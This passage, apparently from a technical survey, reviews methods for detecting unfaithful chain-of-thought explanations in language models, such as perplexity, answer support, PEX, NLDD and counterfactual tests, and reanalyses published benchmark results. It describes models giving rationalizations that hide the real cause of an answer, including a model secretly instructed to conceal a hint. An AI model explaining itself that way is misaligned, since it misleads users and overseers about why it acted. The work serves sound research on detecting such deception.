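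Eleven detection methods then had to label the same chains as faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark scores each method in three ways. Accuracy is the share of chains on which the method agrees with the annotators. F1 ignores the chains that both call faithful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unfaithful chains that the method flags, $FP$ the number of faithful chains that it flags, and $FN$ the number of unfaithful chains that it misses. The third score, Cohen's kappa, corrects accuracy for chance:

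$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy one would expect by chance, given how often the method and the annotators use each label. Guessing gives a kappa of about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The table shows the results for perplexity on the two models whose log-probabilities were available, with kappa multiplied by 100. The last two columns give the kappa of random guessing and of Information Gain, the score that measures how much the question changes the chain's token probabilities.

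| Task | Model | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Kappa, random | Kappa, Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | Llama | 52.3 | 19.2 | −10.3 | −15.3 | 8.3 |
| LogicQA | Qwen | 39.6 | 40.8 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 44.4 | 40.5 | −10.7 | −11.7 | −5.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 66.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 | −16.9 | 2.6 |
| AQuA | Llama | 49.4 | 36.1 | −0.7 | −10.0 | −2.5 |
| AQuA | Qwen | 47.7 | 45.2 | −2.8 | −9.1 | 8.7 |
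| HLE-Bio | Llama | 47.4 | 52.4 | −5.3 | −21.2 | 5.0 |
| HLE-Bio | Qwen | 50.0 | 55.8 | 6.2 | −12.7 | −2.0 |

Perplexity's kappa is negative in six of the eight cases and never above 6.2. This is strong evidence against using perplexity as a test of faithfulness, at least as the benchmark applied it. It is less clear evidence against a weak relation, because no case has more than 100 chains. Each kappa therefore has a standard error of about 10 points or more, and none of the eight differs clearly from zero.

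Perplexity found almost none of the unfaithful chains for Qwen on TruthfulQA, as its F1 of 5.7 shows, even though its accuracy of 66.0 looks like its best result. In this case and both LogicQA cases, two sets of underlying counts fit the three published scores, but only one also fits the scores for random guessing. From that set we can calculate the likelihood ratio, treating every chain that perplexity didn't flag as having low perplexity.

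| Chains | Total | Unfaithful | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Faithful chains with low perplexity | Unfaithful chains with low perplexity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA, Llama | 88 | 34 | 18 | 5 | 76% | 85% | 0.89 |
| LogicQA, Qwen | 96 | 32 | 66 | 20 | 28% | 38% | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 97 | 34 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |

On TruthfulQA, perplexity flagged only one of the 34 unfaithful chains and none of the faithful ones, so its accuracy was barely higher than the 65% that comes from labeling every chain faithful. On LogicQA, low perplexity was somewhat more common among the unfaithful chains for both models. The samples are too small to show that this difference is real, but they don't support the claim that low perplexity is more common among faithful chains.

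The share of chains flagged ranges from 1% to 69% across these three cases, which suggests a badly placed threshold. Shen and colleagues don't report the threshold, or the text that preceded each chain when they scored it. All three scores depend on the threshold, so a poor choice could hide a real difference between the groups. A more informative measure would have been how often a randomly chosen faithful chain has lower perplexity than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. This measure needs no threshold and directly tests the weak form of the assumption.

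Averaging over the eight cases reduces the noise and gives perplexity a kappa of −3.4, with a standard error of about 4 if the cases are independent. In the invented example, 60% of faithful and 50% of unfaithful explanations have low perplexity, and two thirds of all explanations are faithful. A detector that flagged the other explanations, those without low perplexity, as unfaithful would have a kappa of about 9. The benchmark's average is well below this, so even a relation that modest seems unlikely for these labels and this threshold.

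Perplexity had a higher kappa than random guessing in seven of the eight cases, but the random baseline is strange. Its kappa should average about zero, and it does for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini (−0.2). For Llama and Qwen, it is negative in all eight cases and averages −12.8. If the guesses were independent, the chance of eight negative kappas would be 1 in 256. Perhaps the same unlucky sequence of guesses was used for several cases. The counts for the three reconstructed cases are consistent with the published kappas, so an error in calculating kappa seems unlikely, and zero remains the better standard of comparison. The unexplained shift of 13 points is larger than the effect a weak relation would produce, so it is hard to give much weight to small differences in this benchmark.

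Information Gain did little better than perplexity, with an average kappa of 2.7. Answer Tracing, which tracks the probability of the answer over the course of the chain, also did poorly in most cases. Shen and colleagues conclude that token-level probability signals alone are not enough to distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning.

The best method was a stronger language model that read the question, the chain and the answer and judged whether the chain was faithful. Its kappas were 45.6 for Llama and 46.5 for Qwen on LogicQA, and 63.2 and 66.5 on AQuA. Kappa is safer than F1 for this comparison. The judge's F1 of 77.7 on Llama's LogicQA chains is too high for its accuracy if only 34 of them are unfaithful and those are the positive class, so this F1 probably treats faithful chains as the positive class. The judge did much better than perplexity, but how much evidence this gives about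 faithfulness depends on what the labels measure.

### What the labels measure

The two annotators, whom Shen and colleagues describe as experts in the reasoning of language models, labelled the chains independently. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on or were unsure about, refined their categories, and checked each other's labels, discarding any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with kappas from 81.0 to 97.2 across the datasets. But because they had discussed their disagreements and dropped the hardest cases, two readers working separately would probably agree less.

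The annotators saw only the question, the chain and the answer. They judged whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, with instructions to look for rationalization of an answer already chosen, and for gaps, contradictions and missing steps. Among the chains they judged to be rationalizations, the most common sign was an argument that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others (42.0%). Among those they judged to be broken reasoning, the most common sign was a skipped step (47.7%).

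One published example shows how uncertain faithfulness labels can be. The question asks what "coma" originally stood for, and one of the wrong options is "Cessation Of Motor Activity". The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it didn't stand for any phrase, and picks the right option. The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful for "Overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". But the chain doesn't seem to overturn anything, since a word with a Greek root isn't an acronym. Perhaps the annotators thought that having a Greek meaning contradicted not standing for anything. Even if they were right, a contradiction in the written reasoning wouldn't show that the model reached its answer in some other way.

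A label of "faithful" is weaker still. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a verdict that a single explanation is faithful can only be temporary, because researchers may not yet have found the change to the input that exposes an inconsistency. They make this point about tests that edit the input, but it applies even more strongly to annotators who only read the text. In the exam example, these annotators would probably label the textbook argument for B faithful.

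The judge model has the same weakness. Its prompt describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as the annotators' instructions, including abrupt changes of conclusion and hidden steps. When the judge and annotators agree, it shows that a language model can apply this rubric to a text much as people do, but both could still be wrong about the computation. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to check the labels against the model's internal activity.

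The labels seem to capture more than plain mistakes. A second judge, which looked for errors in each step, agreed with them only weakly on LogicQA (kappas of 17.0 and 17.8). There is also some evidence that the labels reflect whether the answer depends on the chain. In another of the benchmark's tests, the researchers insert a mistake into the chain and call the chain unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This test agreed with the labels on Llama's algebra chains with a kappa of 54.0, although it never looks for skipped steps or one-sided arguments. The agreement was much lower for Qwen on the same task (10.7) and for Llama on LogicQA (12.3). The labels may therefore reflect the chain's role in tightly connected calculations, but less so elsewhere.

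Perplexity should detect some of the labelled kinds of unfaithfulness more easily than others. The scoring model is likely to assign low probability to a sudden reversal, so this should be one of the easier kinds to detect, though one improbable sentence may have little effect on the average over a long chain. A one-sided argument for the chosen option need not be improbable. The benchmark contains no sample of smooth chains known to omit a decisive cause, the chains for which the likelihood assumption looks most doubtful. Its results therefore show that perplexity is bad at finding visible flaws in reasoning, but not how well it would detect hidden causes. Sun makes the general point that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary.

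### From accuracy to faithfulness

The benchmark took its perplexity method from Cui and colleagues, who wanted models to write shorter chains of thought without giving more wrong answers. They needed to tell which steps were important, and hypothesized that a step is crucial to the model's decision-making if removing it changes perplexity a lot.

For prompts with worked examples, the procedure is as follows:

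1. Remove one step from all the examples in the prompt.
2. Have the model answer a few dozen other questions with the shortened examples, and calculate the average perplexity of what it writes.
3. Repeat this for each step, and find the step whose removal gives the lowest average.
4. Cut that step, merging it into a neighbouring one where the text would otherwise make no sense.
5. Start again with the shortened examples, until the chosen number of steps is gone.

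Merging matters when a later step uses an earlier result. In one example, 4 of the 40 students in a class are absent and three quarters of the rest are in the classroom. If the step 40 − 4 = 36 is removed, the next line uses 36 without showing how it was calculated. Merging the two steps gives (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

Cui and colleagues used the method to cut the worked examples for linear equations from seven steps to four, and accuracy stayed about the same for every model they tested except Llama 3 8B, one of five. Removing steps at random or asking the model to be concise generally lowered accuracy more for a similar reduction in length. These results, like the correlations between perplexity and accuracy in the same paper, show that perplexity can help to find steps that a model doesn't need for a correct answer. None of the experiments tests whether the remaining steps describe how the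 model reached its answer.

It might seem that accuracy could serve as a bridge, since correct answers more often have faithful chains. The bridge is weak. If perplexity has no connection with faithfulness except through correctness, its correlation with faithfulness is the product of two correlations:

$$r(\text{perplexity}, \text{faithful}) = r(\text{perplexity}, \text{correct}) \times r(\text{correct}, \text{faithful})$$

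In the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, the second factor is 0.286. If the first is −0.5 for individual chains, the product is only −0.14. Cui and colleagues found stronger correlations than −0.5, but they compared averages over many questions, which smooths out most of the variation between chains. When the right answers are available, calling a chain unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong works better than using perplexity. Over all 1,183 chains, this rule has a kappa of 28.6, several times perplexity's best result.

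Cui and colleagues lower perplexity by leaving out steps, but the benchmark's annotators recorded skipped steps more often than any other sign of unfaithfulness. The merging procedure should prevent the worst gaps. Still, a model that has learned to shorten its chains this way could produce one that has low perplexity and a correct answer but that the annotators would judge unfaithful. Neither the low perplexity nor the correct answer would show whether the missing step had played a part in the model's computation.

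### Agreement between repeated explanations

Studies of confidence provide more favourable evidence. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* examined whether models' explanations are more faithful when the models are more certain of them. It tested three GPT models on 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of maths word problems and two of commonsense questions.

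The researchers first asked the models to state their confidence, which is the simplest way to measure it. Stated confidence was almost always very high, averaging 94.46%, so it couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The researchers therefore also measured how much a model's explanations agreed with one another. In one version, they gave the model ten paraphrases of each question (for example, "How many peaches does Steven possess?" in place of "How many peaches does Steven have?"). In the other, they asked the original question and sampled five explanations at temperature 1.

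To compare two chains of thought, a separate language model checked which of their steps implied one another. If chain $a$ has $N_a$ steps, chain $b$ has $N_b$ steps, and $E(a_i, b_j)$ is 1 when two steps match and 0 when they don't, then the agreement is

$$A(a,b) = \frac{1}{N_a + N_b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_a} \max_j E(a_i, b_j) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_b} \max_i E(a_i, b_j)\right)$$

For example, if two of the three steps in one chain have a match, and three of the four steps in the other chain do, the agreement is 5/7, or about 0.71. The model's confidence in an explanation is that explanation's average agreement with the alternatives.

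The researchers measured faithfulness by cutting each chain short after every step, and gave a lower score if the model usually reached its final answer early. For InstructGPT, they report that confidence correlated positively with faithfulness on four of the five datasets.

This result compares whole datasets rather than individual explanations, because the faithfulness score was calculated only per dataset. Each dataset has one average confidence and one faithfulness score, and the finding is apparently that four of the five points follow an upward trend. Differences between the datasets could easily produce this trend. A maths problem with several calculations allows few different chains, so agreement is likely to be high. The model also can't answer such a problem until it has done the calculations, so the chain scores as faithful. Agreement and faithfulness could then rise together across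 datasets even if, within each dataset, the chains that agreed most were no more faithful than the others.

The same paper reports a positive correlation between confidence and faithfulness for another kind of explanation, a ranked list of the most important words in the question. Confidence is the share of the top three words that keep their rank when the model explains itself again. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the listed words with synonyms, asked for a new list, and checked whether the synonyms appeared at the expected ranks. These measures overlap, because a model that produces stable lists will tend to do well on both, whether or not the listed words had much effect on its answer.

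The researchers also say that correct answers have more certain explanations, but their significance tests are less conclusive. The difference between right and wrong answers reached the usual 5% level in none of the ten comparisons with GPT-3.5 and in four of the ten with InstructGPT.

Even if the correlation between sample agreement and faithfulness holds up, it would support only one version of the likelihood assumption. Agreement between samples measures how much of the model's probability goes to explanations with the same content, whatever their wording, which is roughly the probability of a reason summed over all its phrasings. A single explanation with that content can still have high perplexity because its wording is unusual, and the paper didn't measure perplexity.

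### Uncertainty about the answer and about each step

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures faithfulness for individual chains and relates it to entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It uses five open-weight models on two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that require several facts.

The method compares what the chain says with what the model relies on. First, a capable language model reads the chain and works out which earlier steps each later step needs. These are its supporting steps. Then the researchers look at how the explained model's predictions change with the steps it can see. For the answer, they compare two changes:

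- $D_2$ is the change in the model's distribution over answers when it sees the supporting steps as well as the question.
- $D_1$ is the further change when it sees all the other steps too.

If the written reasoning accounts for the model's reliance on earlier steps, then $D_1$ should be small. The unfaithfulness of the answer step is the share of the total change that the supporting steps don't explain:

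$$U = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

The researchers calculate the same share for each intermediate step, and for the whole chain by adding up the changes over all steps.

To check the measure, they privately told Qwen3 30B that an expert considered its original answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one maths dataset and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the other, while the score for the whole chain stayed about the same. When they instead secretly gave the model an outline of the intermediate goals, the score for the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the questions that require several facts and by about one point on the maths datasets. Hidden help therefore raised the scores roughly where one would expect, though some of the changes are small.

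Unfaithfulness at the answer step correlated with higher entropy over the answer's tokens for every model and dataset. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.330 to 0.796. For whole chains, there was no clear relation. With Qwen3 30B, for instance, the correlations on the three datasets were 0.044, 0.145 and 0.086.

The answer-level result is the strongest evidence so far that certainty and faithfulness are correlated, but part of the correlation may follow from how the measure works. Additional steps can change the answer's distribution only if the model is still uncertain after the supporting steps. If it is already certain, $D_1$ is close to zero, and the entropy after the full chain will usually be low too. This would help explain why the correlation is stronger for $D_1$ alone (0.483 to 0.883) than for the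 share. Since the entropy is the answer's, the result is only weak evidence about whether a more probable *explanation* is more faithful.

A less prominent result in the same paper comes closer to perplexity. It compares the unfaithfulness of each intermediate step with the average entropy of that step's own tokens. For text that a model samples at a temperature of 1, the entropy at a position is the expected negative log-probability of the token it will write there:

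$$H_t = -\sum_k p(k \mid x, e_{<t}) \log p(k \mid x, e_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e_t \mid x, e_{<t})\big]$$

A step with high entropy tends to have high perplexity. If the likelihood assumption held throughout the chain, unfaithful steps should have higher entropy wherever they occur. The correlation was clearly positive at the answer, but was much weaker for steps further from the answer and sometimes turned negative. Most steps in a long chain are far from the answer, and a perplexity calculated over the whole chain would combine these different relations into one number.

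The paper also found no consistent relation between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. This is another reason to doubt that evidence about accuracy can substitute for evidence about faithfulness.

### Pairs of explanations from edited models

A better test would compare explanations that are alike except in faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, came close by changing the facts that models had learned. Suppose one copy of a model has learned that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, and the reverse should hold for the explanation that calls her a lawyer. The two explanations have almost the same length, style and structure,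 so the usual confounds hardly arise.

Zaman and Srivastava call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. To evaluate a measure of faithfulness, they use it to score both explanations in each pair with the same edited model. The measure's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher. The published version counts ties as half, so random scores give a diagnosticity of 0.5. The framework covers fact-checking, analogies, counting objects in a category, and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Measures that alter the chain of thought gave mixed results, and which one did best varied with the task and the model.

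In the preprint, Zaman and Srivastava use perplexity to check whether the edits worked, not as one of the measures they evaluate. They assume that faithful explanations should have lower perplexity than unfaithful ones, so a successful edit should make the explanation that matches it more probable. On fact-checking, the supposedly faithful explanation had the lower perplexity in nearly all pairs. This happened less often for multi-step reasoning and counting, and in fewer than half of the pairs for analogies.

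These figures can't be evidence for the likelihood assumption, because the comparison relies on that assumption to check the labels. If the edits had worked everywhere, the figures could count as perplexity's own diagnosticity, and perplexity would beat every other measure on fact-checking, where the best score in the preprint was 0.824.

The success on fact-checking also has a simpler explanation. In the main experiments, the researchers edit a model by putting the new fact in its prompt. With "Rihanna is a researcher" in the prompt, the model can copy most of the matching explanation. Copying makes that explanation more probable than the one about the lawyer, even if the model answered no for a reason unrelated to the fact.

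The analogy task gives the faithful explanation less of an advantage. In one question, the model has to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with either Tonga or France. A model told that the capital of France is Lyon can still answer France, because Paris remains a French city. Its faithful explanation should then be "Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece", while "The capital of France is Paris, as the capital of Greece is Athens" should be unfaithful. In most pairs of this kind, the explanation about capitals had the lower perplexity.

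Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the edit failed because it conflicted with a widely known fact. If the model still treated Paris as the capital, the label is wrong and perplexity may be right. But the edit could also have worked. A sentence as familiar as "The capital of France is Paris" might remain probable in a model that no longer relies on it, just as the schoolbook account of addition is probable in a model that adds another way. In that case the label is right and perplexity is misleading. The perplexities are the same under both readings, so they can't show which is correct.

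To decide between them, researchers would need to check the edits without using perplexity, for example by asking the model questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava say they relied on perplexity because building such checks for their tasks would take substantial effort. It would also help to edit the fact into the model's parameters, as they did in a secondary experiment, so that the prompt contains nothing to copy. If the edits were confirmed this way, the existing pairs would be a fairly clean test of whether the faithful explanation is the more probable one.

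## Measuring the answer's probability instead of the explanation's

Perplexity measures how expected the wording of an explanation is. Other measures ask what the explanation does to the answer. The simplest is answer support, the amount by which an explanation $e$ raises the probability that the model gives to its answer $y$ after the prompt $x$:

$$\text{support}(e) = p(y \mid x, e) - p(y \mid x)$$

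If the model gives B a probability of 0.6 after the prompt alone and 0.9 after the prompt and the explanation, the support is 0.3.

The explanation's own probability doesn't appear in this formula, so an explanation with low perplexity can give an answer little support, and one with high perplexity can give it a lot. For example, "Let's look at each option in turn" is very probable but doesn't favor any option. "It must be B, because my grandmother was born in Bern" is improbable, but a model given this explanation will probably answer B.

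For a chain of thought, support is direct evidence about causal faithfulness, because it measures whether the answer depends on the text. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so a researcher has to insert it into the prompt and ask the question again. The result then applies to the second answer rather than the one the model was explaining.

### Confidence along the chain

Answer Tracing, one of the detection methods in the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, follows the answer's probability as the chain unfolds. Let $e_{<i}$ be the part of the chain before token $i$, and $e_{\leq i}$ the same text with that token included. The token then changes the answer's probability by

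$$\Delta_i = p(y \mid e_{\leq i}) - p(y \mid e_{<i})$$

These changes add up to the support of the whole chain, so the method breaks answer support into small steps.

Shen and colleagues expect a faithful chain to show a "generally increasing trend in" $\Delta_i$. They probably mean that most values of $\Delta_i$ should be positive, since they introduce the method as a check on whether confidence grows. Taken literally, the phrase means that confidence should rise faster and faster. A chain that takes the answer's probability from 0.25 to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 would then fail, because its changes shrink from 0.45 to 0.15 to 0.05, even though confidence rises at every step.

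Even that rule seems wrong for many good chains. If a model seriously considers D before rejecting it, the probability of B should fall for a while. A chain that argues for B from beginning to end has no such dip, but one-sided argument was the sign that the benchmark's annotators most often recorded for rationalization. This may be part of the reason that Answer Tracing had a negative kappa in seven of its eight cases. (On Llama's logic questions, its published scores imply that it flagged 75 of 88 chains as unfaithful.)

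### Weight of evidence

An explanation of an answer shouldn't explain the opposite answer equally well. Zhao and Daumé give an example in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, where GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was genuine and also why it was fake. Both explanations cited the review's positive language.

Their measure, Prediction-EXplanation consistency (PEX), compares the probability of the explanation after the model's answer with its probability after the opposite answer, $\neg y$:

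$$C(e) = \log \frac{p(e \mid x, y)}{p(e \mid x, \neg y)}$$

An explanation gets no credit for being probable if it would be just as probable after the opposite answer. Stock phrases and rare words should have little effect, because they affect both probabilities about equally.

This is a version of the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how far a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. By Bayes' theorem, it equals the change that the explanation makes to the log-odds of the answer:

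$$C(e) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, e)}{p(\neg y \mid x, e)} - \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(\neg y \mid x)}$$

Zhao and Daumé use this second form in their experiments because the probability of a whole text depends on its length and is harder to estimate reliably. They insert the explanation into the prompt under the label "Analysis" and ask for the answer again. A score of zero means that the explanation makes no difference. They treat an explanation as inconsistent if it scores below zero and consistent if it scores above 2. If the logarithm is natural, a score above 2 means that the explanation multiplies the odds of the answer by at least 7.4.

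Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Yi 1.5 9B on telling genuine hotel and product reviews from fake ones. The original models did little better than guessing, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on labeled reviews. Scores were negative for 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama's and 61.7% of Yi's. Zhao and Daumé summarize this as more than 62% of explanations lacking consistency, and conclude that those explanations must also be unfaithful.

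That conclusion seems too strong. Mistral's average score on hotel reviews was −5.6, so a typical explanation reduced the odds of the model's own answer by a factor of about 270. It is hard to believe that its explanations supported the opposite answer that strongly. More likely, fine-tuning had taught the models to answer directly after a review, so inserting an analysis made them less confident regardless of its content. A drop in confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 gives a score of −4.7, even though the model's answer stays the same.

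Zhao and Daumé compared three prompt formats and found moderate to strong correlations between the rankings of explanations under each. This supports using PEX to compare explanations, but it doesn't show that zero is the right boundary between support and opposition. Inserting an analysis with no relevant content would give a better baseline.

### Corrupting a step of the chain

Researchers can also damage the explanation and see how much confidence the model loses. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a measure called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD):

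1. Take a chain of thought that leads to the right answer.
2. Put a mistake in one step, such as a wrong sum or a swapped name, and delete all the steps after it.
3. Discard the damaged chain if its length has changed by more than two tokens or its perplexity has risen too much.
4. Compare the model's confidence in the right answer after the original chain and after the damaged one.

Confidence here is the gap between the logit of the best correct token and that of the best incorrect token, divided by a constant $S$ that reflects how widely the model's logits usually vary. If $LD$ is this scaled gap, then

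$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the damage made little difference, and a negative score means the damage made the model more confident.

Ye and colleagues introduce $S$ to make different models comparable, but it has no effect on the score because it divides every term in the fraction and cancels. Dividing by the original gap makes the models comparable, but it also makes the average sensitive to cases where that gap is small. If the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.5, the score is −4,900, and one such case among 100 would lower the average by 49 points. Ye and colleagues exclude only gaps smaller than a millionth.

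On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B both scored above 96. On a set of logical deductions, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6, while Gemma 2 9B scored −52.5 despite answering 99% of the questions correctly. Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's chains as post-hoc rationalizations that don't drive the answer. But a chain with no influence on the answer should score near zero. If the average isn't distorted by a few small gaps, a score of −52.5 implies that the chains lowered the answer's probability.

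The third step of the procedure shows that damaging a chain can greatly reduce its support for the answer while changing its perplexity only modestly. For the maths problems, the damaged chain's perplexity under the same model could be at most 1.5 times the original's. Within that limit, Llama and DeepSeek lost more than 96% of their confidence gap, though some of the loss may have come from the deleted steps rather than the mistake.

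The effect also depended on the position of the damaged step, peaking 70–85% of the way through the chain, for example at the fifth of six steps on the maths problems. Ye and colleagues call this point the reasoning horizon and report that later steps had little or negative effect on the answer. Perplexity weights every token equally, including those after the horizon.

### Alternative inputs that fit the explanation

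An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's answer. This idea comes from explanations that highlight parts of the input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the standard formula. If $s(x)$ is the probability of the answer and $x^R$ is the input with everything except the highlighted words removed, then

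$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

A low value means the highlighted words are enough. A companion measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the answer's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, and a large drop is a good sign. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the exam prompt contained two notes, both giving B as the answer, and an explanation highlighted only one. That note would be sufficient, but deleting it would change nothing because the other would remain.

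A free-text explanation isn't a part of the input, so there is nothing to keep or delete. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, therefore consider other inputs that could have the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model's answers to those inputs match its answers to the original:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} p(y \mid x')\, p(x' \mid e)$$

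Here $p(x' \mid e)$ is how likely each alternative input $x'$ is, given the explanation.

They also prove that an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another if the model's answer varies among inputs that fit the explanation. An example is the explanation "Only B satisfies both conditions in the question." If the inputs are other exam questions for which this is true, a capable model will answer B every time and the explanation will look sufficient. If they also include the original question without the note, the model will sometimes answer D and the explanation will look less sufficient.

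Nguyen and colleagues' solution is to have the model itself supply the distribution of inputs. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives the explanation and writes alternative inputs that fit it. The model answers these too, and a score called SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency) compares the new distribution of answers with the original one.

This should penalize vague explanations, which raw probability tends to favor. "Something in the prompt influenced me" fits almost any question, so the answers to the alternative questions would vary widely. However, "The answer is B" might score very well, because the model could write questions whose answer is B and then answer them correctly, even though the explanation gives no reason for the answer.

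Nguyen and colleagues report that models' explanations are generally insufficient, even with inputs the models selected themselves. SCSuff's results matched those from tests of planted features where both applied. The score correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy and the entropy of the answer; an earlier abstract, *Sufficiency is Relative*, describes it as uncorrelated with size, accuracy and uncertainty. On this measure, then, a model's certainty about its answer is weak evidence of whether its explanation is sufficient.

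### The correlational counterfactual test

Unlike the measures so far, which all start from the explanation, a counterfactual test changes something in the prompt and checks whether the explanation reflects the change. In the simplest version, an explanation fails if inserting a word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention that word. This version counts a fall in the top answer's probability from 51% to 49% as a change, but not a fall from 99% to 51%. A model could also pass every time by repeating the whole prompt in its explanation.

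Siegel and colleagues designed the correlational counterfactual test to solve both problems. For each inserted word, they measure the total shift in the probabilities of all the possible answers:

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big| p(y \mid x_{\text{after}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{before}}) \big|$$

This is 0 if the probabilities don't move and 1 if they move entirely to other answers. In the example of the joyous horses, the shift is about 0.71. The researchers then record whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word ($M = 1$) or not ($M = 0$). The score is the correlation between the two over many insertions:

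$$\text{CCT} = \text{corr}(I, M)$$

A high score means that explanations tend to mention the changes that mattered and omit the ones that didn't. Repeating the whole prompt no longer raises the score, because $M$ is then always 1 and can't correlate with anything.

A correlation still has to balance leaving out insertions that changed the answer against mentioning ones that didn't. Suppose that 5 of 100 insertions change the answer completely and the other 95 have no effect. A terse model that mentions two of the five and nothing else gets a correlation of 0.62. A wordier model that mentions all five, along with ten irrelevant insertions, gets 0.55. The terse model scores higher although it leaves out three of the five causes, and someone checking a medical diagnosis might well prefer the wordier one.

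In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied this tradeoff across 75 models from 13 families and examined how far models could game such metrics. They also proposed the phi-CCT, a simplified version of the test that they say doesn't need token probabilities. Researchers can therefore use it on closed models that don't return log-probabilities.

### Both measures on the exam question

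Suppose that the note in the running example changes the model's probabilities as follows (all the numbers in this example are invented).

| Option | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.10 |

To measure answer support, a researcher adds each explanation to the prompt and checks the probability of B again.

| Explanation | Probability of B | Support |
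|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| "The note said B" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The textbook argument | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Both explanations support the answer, and the unfaithful one supports it more. Removing the note from the prompt wouldn't solve this. The textbook argument might then raise B from 0.10 to 0.60, while "The note said B" might raise it to 0.40, because that sentence would act as a hint. Answer support compares the prompt with and without an explanation. The note is either in both prompts or in neither, so the comparison can't measure the note's effect.

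The counterfactual test compares the prompt with and without the note. The total shift in the answer's probability is 0.70, so a faithful explanation should mention the note, but the textbook argument clearly omits it.

A correlation needs more than one change, so suppose that the researcher tries four. Two models respond to them identically but explain themselves differently.

| Addition to the prompt | Shift in probabilities | Model 1 mentions it | Model 2 mentions it |
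|---|---|---|---|
| The note saying B | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| A detail in one of the conditions | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| An adjective in option C | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| The name of the exam board | 0.05 | No | No |

Model 1 scores 0.97. Model 2, which always argues from the question, scores −0.47.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that targeted tests detect failures only for features chosen in advance, so this test reveals the note's influence only because the researcher thought of varying the note. Mentioning a feature is also not the same as admitting its influence. "The note says B, but I worked the answer out myself" would count as a mention, even though it denies the note's influence, unless someone checked what it claimed.

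### Persuasive rationalizations

The main objection to answer support, as the exam example shows, is that a good argument raises the answer's probability regardless of what caused the answer. Rationalizations are often good arguments, so they can raise it too.

Zhao and Daumé can reply that they present consistency as a necessary condition for faithfulness, not as proof of it, so low support should count against an explanation but high support shouldn't settle the matter in its favor. This is sensible when the explanation claims to give good reasons, but it works less well when the real cause was a bad reason. A model might follow a note without comment but give the note less weight once the text says "I chose B because a note told me to." The explanation would then lower the probability of B even though it was accurate.

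A researcher could reduce the problem by also asking the model for its best argument for D. If that argument raises the probability of D as much as the textbook argument raises the probability of B, arguments probably shift the model's answer easily, and the increase for B is weak evidence that the textbook argument produced the original answer. This control would still miss a rationalization if the model couldn't produce an equally persuasive argument for D.

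### Models that are already certain

Answer support also has little room to rise when the model is confident from the start. If answer B already has a probability of 0.98, no explanation can add more than 0.02. This may be common. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

Log-odds make small gains near certainty easier to see. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as an increase from 0.50 to 0.67. But log-odds also magnify small differences that may not matter, as the negative PEX scores may show. Damaging the chain avoids the ceiling, since a mistake can lower the model's confidence in the answer even when that confidence has little room to rise.

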